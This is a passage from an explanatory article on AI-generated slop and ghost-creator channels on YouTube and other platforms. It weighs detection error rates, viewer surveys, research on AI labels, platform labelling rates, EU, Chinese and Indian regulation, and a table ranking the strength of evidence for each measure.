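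That was fast, but it took an outside investigation to find the channels. A co-founder of Virelox, a company that creates accounts for clients, has boasted of more than 500 ghost creators, according to The Next Web. Nobody has audited that figure, but 20 channels would be only 4% of a network that size.

### Mistakes, and a survey to find slop

Mathur and colleagues report an overturn rate below 1% for their system. Louderback, in *THE SLOP PURGE HAS ARRIVED*, a newsletter for the creator industry, objects that this rate counts only people who appealed and won. Even 1% of 50,000 groups is 500. He worries about podcast networks, children's studios and firms that translate videos, because they also run several channels with the same templates and upload schedules.

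The researchers' tests support his concern to some extent. When the language model was confident enough to act automatically against AI-narrated stories, about 5% of its decisions were wrong. The real error rate could be lower, because the system also requires a suspicious group of channels. But a 5% error rate could still produce an overturn rate below 1% if most of the people affected didn't appeal or lost their appeals.

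YouTube has also been testing a survey that asks viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, whether a video is AI slop. This could detect careless videos that automated checks miss. It would also let viewers object to a video they watched to the end, even though watch time alone would suggest they liked it.

The accuracy of viewers' flags will depend on how common slop is. Suppose 20 of every 100 videos are slop, and viewers correctly flag 16 of them but also wrongly flag 8 of the other 80. A third of the flagged videos, 8 out of 24, would be mistakes. In a category where only 2 videos in 100 are slop, if viewers made errors at the same rates, about 86% of the flagged videos would be mistakes. Viewers may also mark down a political video because they dislike its message. YouTube doesn't appear to have published results showing how large these problems are.

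According to Constantin, human creators who never show their faces complain that YouTube's recommender favours people on camera and penalises faceless channels, even if a person made everything. This evidence is anecdotal, and a channel can lose views for many reasons. But if YouTube did treat a visible face as a sign of human work, it would favour the ghost creators over someone who researches, writes and narrates her own history videos.

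Some creators also suspect that Google might use the survey answers to train its own video models, though there is no public evidence that it does. If it did, it could train a reward model on the answers and use that model to train a video generator, which might learn to make mass-produced video that viewers don't recognise as slop.

### What a label changes

A label works by correcting a viewer's belief about where a post came from. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested several labels in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Every label made people less likely to believe a post's claim. But labels that said only that AI had made the content had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post.

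Gallegos and colleagues found even less effect with political arguments in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages changed people's views by about 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly affect the size of that change, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

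The results are consistent with each other if a label matters most when a post depends on looking real. A picture of a flooded city loses its value as evidence once viewers know that a model made it, but an argument for a policy is no weaker because a model wrote it. However, both studies measured what people said they would do, not what they did in a feed.

Labels have even less effect on openly artificial posts. Suppose 30% of viewers think a video is real, and 10% of them share it, while 4% of the others share it because they enjoy it or agree with it, so 5.8% of all viewers share it. A label that corrects every mistaken viewer would reduce this to 4%, a fall of almost a third. Now suppose the video shows a politician as a cartoon villain, and only 5% of viewers think it's real. People who share it to insult the politician already know it's artificial, so the same label would only reduce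 sharing from 4.3% to 4%, a fall of 7%.

A label could even help a provocative post spread if viewers argue in the replies about whether AI should make such things, since some platforms rank posts higher when they get more replies. Nobody seems to have tested this on a live platform.

Labels also do little if platforms seldom apply them. In 2025, the publication Indicator put 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube and found the platforms labelled only about 30% of them. At that rate, if half the videos in a feed were AI-made, 15 of every 100 would be labelled. A viewer who assumed the other 85 were real would be wrong in 35 cases, or about 41% of the time.

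YouTube has since started to label AI videos automatically, using its own detection, watermarks and metadata, so its labelling rate may now be higher. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' policies, found that nine platforms rely on watermarks or metadata. These identify AI content from ordinary users of mainstream tools, but not from people who remove them or use a generator that never adds them. Ghost creators' videos can also go unlabelled, because the person on screen is real and YouTube's disclosure rules don't cover the use of AI to write a script.

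The same study found that platforms enforce their labelling rules more loosely than their bans on harmful content. Only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal when the platform had wrongly labelled their handmade work as AI. A wrong label could do much more harm to a photojournalist's picture than to a joke.

YouTube told Fortune (2026) that it is developing AI labels for YouTube Kids but gave no date. Many of the children watching can't read yet, so the labels would only work if parents acted on them or a setting hid labelled videos. YouTube's payment rules may have more effect, because they already let reviewers reduce or stop advertising income for children's videos that make no sense. YouTube describes such videos as a common result of mass production.

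### Does the law reach the ranking or the pay?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative models to mark their output in a way that software can detect. People who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date, and the EU has since negotiated a short extension for generators already on the market. These duties would cover someone who runs AI news channels for income and shows realistic fake footage on them. They don't affect how platforms rank posts or pay creators, and content that attacks immigrants can comply with them if it is labelled.

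The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, goes further by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to public debate. It lists changes to recommender systems among the ways to do so. These platforms must also explain the main factors in their recommendations and offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. DFRLab argues that undisclosed AI news channels could fall under these duties. The law therefore covers the ranking objective, but it doesn't specify what a platform should maximise. In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over addictive design, including its recommender. This shows that regulators are willing to look at ranking, although the case isn't about hostility or AI content.

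The same law generally requires a platform that stops someone's payments to give reasons and offer a way to complain. This could help a creator in Europe if a reviewer mistakes their channel for an AI operation, but the law doesn't require platforms to stop paying for rage bait.

China has had a broader labelling rule since 1 September 2025. AI companies must add visible labels and hidden marks, users must declare AI content when they post it, and platforms must check for the marks and label content they suspect is AI-made. India amended its rules in February 2026 to require a prominent label on AI content. Large platforms there must also ask users to declare AI content and use technical means to verify what they declare. Neither country's labelling rules change what creators earn. China regulates ranking through separate rules from 2022, which require platforms to promote officially approved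 values and let users switch off personalised recommendations. These rules show that a government can intervene directly in ranking, but giving it power over which opinions spread has obvious dangers.

### How strong is the evidence?

The measures run here from the strongest evidence to the weakest:

| Measure | What researchers have measured | What is plausible but untested |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or withdrawing pay | Writers and YouTubers changed what they made or how much | AI operators leave hostile subjects when these stop paying |
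| Labels | Less belief in claims, little change in intended engagement | Operators make fewer realistic fakes because labels reduce their value |
| Account removals | Number of accounts removed, and a few cases of apparent replacement | Operators give up after repeated removals |
| Viewer surveys | No published results | Low ratings reduce reach or pay for careless videos |
| Legal duties | No published effect on what creators make | Fines lead platforms to change their ranking or enforcement |

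Pay comes first because the Kenyan news site randomly assigned writers to different contracts and recorded what they published. That experiment supports changing what a platform pays for, which isn't quite the same as banning certain channels from payment. Chaimanowong's proposed bonus for high-earning posts would also change what a platform pays for, but so far it exists only in a model.

The label experiments were also randomised, and larger, but they studied viewers rather than creators. Platforms could probably work out the missing number for removals, since they know which bank account receives a channel's money and can often tell when the same person opens a new channel. YouTube could also test the effect of its payment rules by withdrawing payment from a random half of the channels that break them, waiting three months before acting on the other half, and comparing what the two groups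 upload in the meantime.
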